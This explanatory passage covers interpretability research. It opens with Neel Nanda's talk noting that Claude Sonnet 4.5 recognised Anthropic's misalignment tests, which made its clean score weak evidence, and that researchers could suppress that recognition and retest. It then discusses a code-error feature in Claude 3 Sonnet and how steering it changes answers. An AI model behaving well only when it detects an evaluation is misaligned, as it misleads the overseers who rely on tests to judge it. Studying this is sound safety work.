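At Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda, who worked out how the network for modular addition works, has moved his team to what he calls a more pragmatic vision. His talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* begins with Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to show none. But the model had recognised that it was being tested, so its perfect score was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. To measure the effect of this recognition, researchers can suppress the activity that represents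 it and repeat the tests. They can do this without understanding the whole model, as long as they can detect and change that one state.

### Checking one claim from both sides

One claim is that Claude 3 Sonnet can recognise a mistake in a computer program. Templeton and colleagues gave it a short Python function for adding two numbers, "left" and "right", with the second name misspelt as "rihgt" in the addition. When the program then called the function, Claude correctly predicted an error message. It might have recognised that the program couldn't run, or it might have learned that odd spellings in code often come before error messages.

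The researchers found a feature that became active at the misspelt name. This finding alone is as ambiguous as the answer, because the feature might simply detect typing errors, so they varied the input. The feature was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, and when a program divided by zero, where nothing is misspelt. It was not active on "turn rihgt" in a set of directions, so it is not a general detector of typing errors.

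They then changed the feature's value. Forcing it to a high value made Claude produce an error message for a correct program. Forcing it to a negative value made Claude ignore the misspelling and give the answer the correct program would have given. So the feature can affect whether Claude treats a program as faulty, but both values were outside the normal range. To show that Claude relies on the feature, the researchers would need to set it to zero on a faulty program and find that Claude no longer predicted the error.

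New behavioural tests could also show whether the feature's name is too broad. The researchers conclude that it represents a wide variety of errors in code, but most of their examples are mistakes that make a program crash or report a problem. Suppose a function called "add" subtracts its second number from its first. It runs without an error message but gives the wrong result. If Claude points out the mistake while the feature stays inactive, some other part of the network has recognised it, and "code error" is too broad a name for this feature. If the feature is active but Claude says the program is fine, the network has the information but Claude isn't using it in its answer. If Claude misses the mistake and the feature stays inactive, Claude may recognise only errors that stop a program from running.
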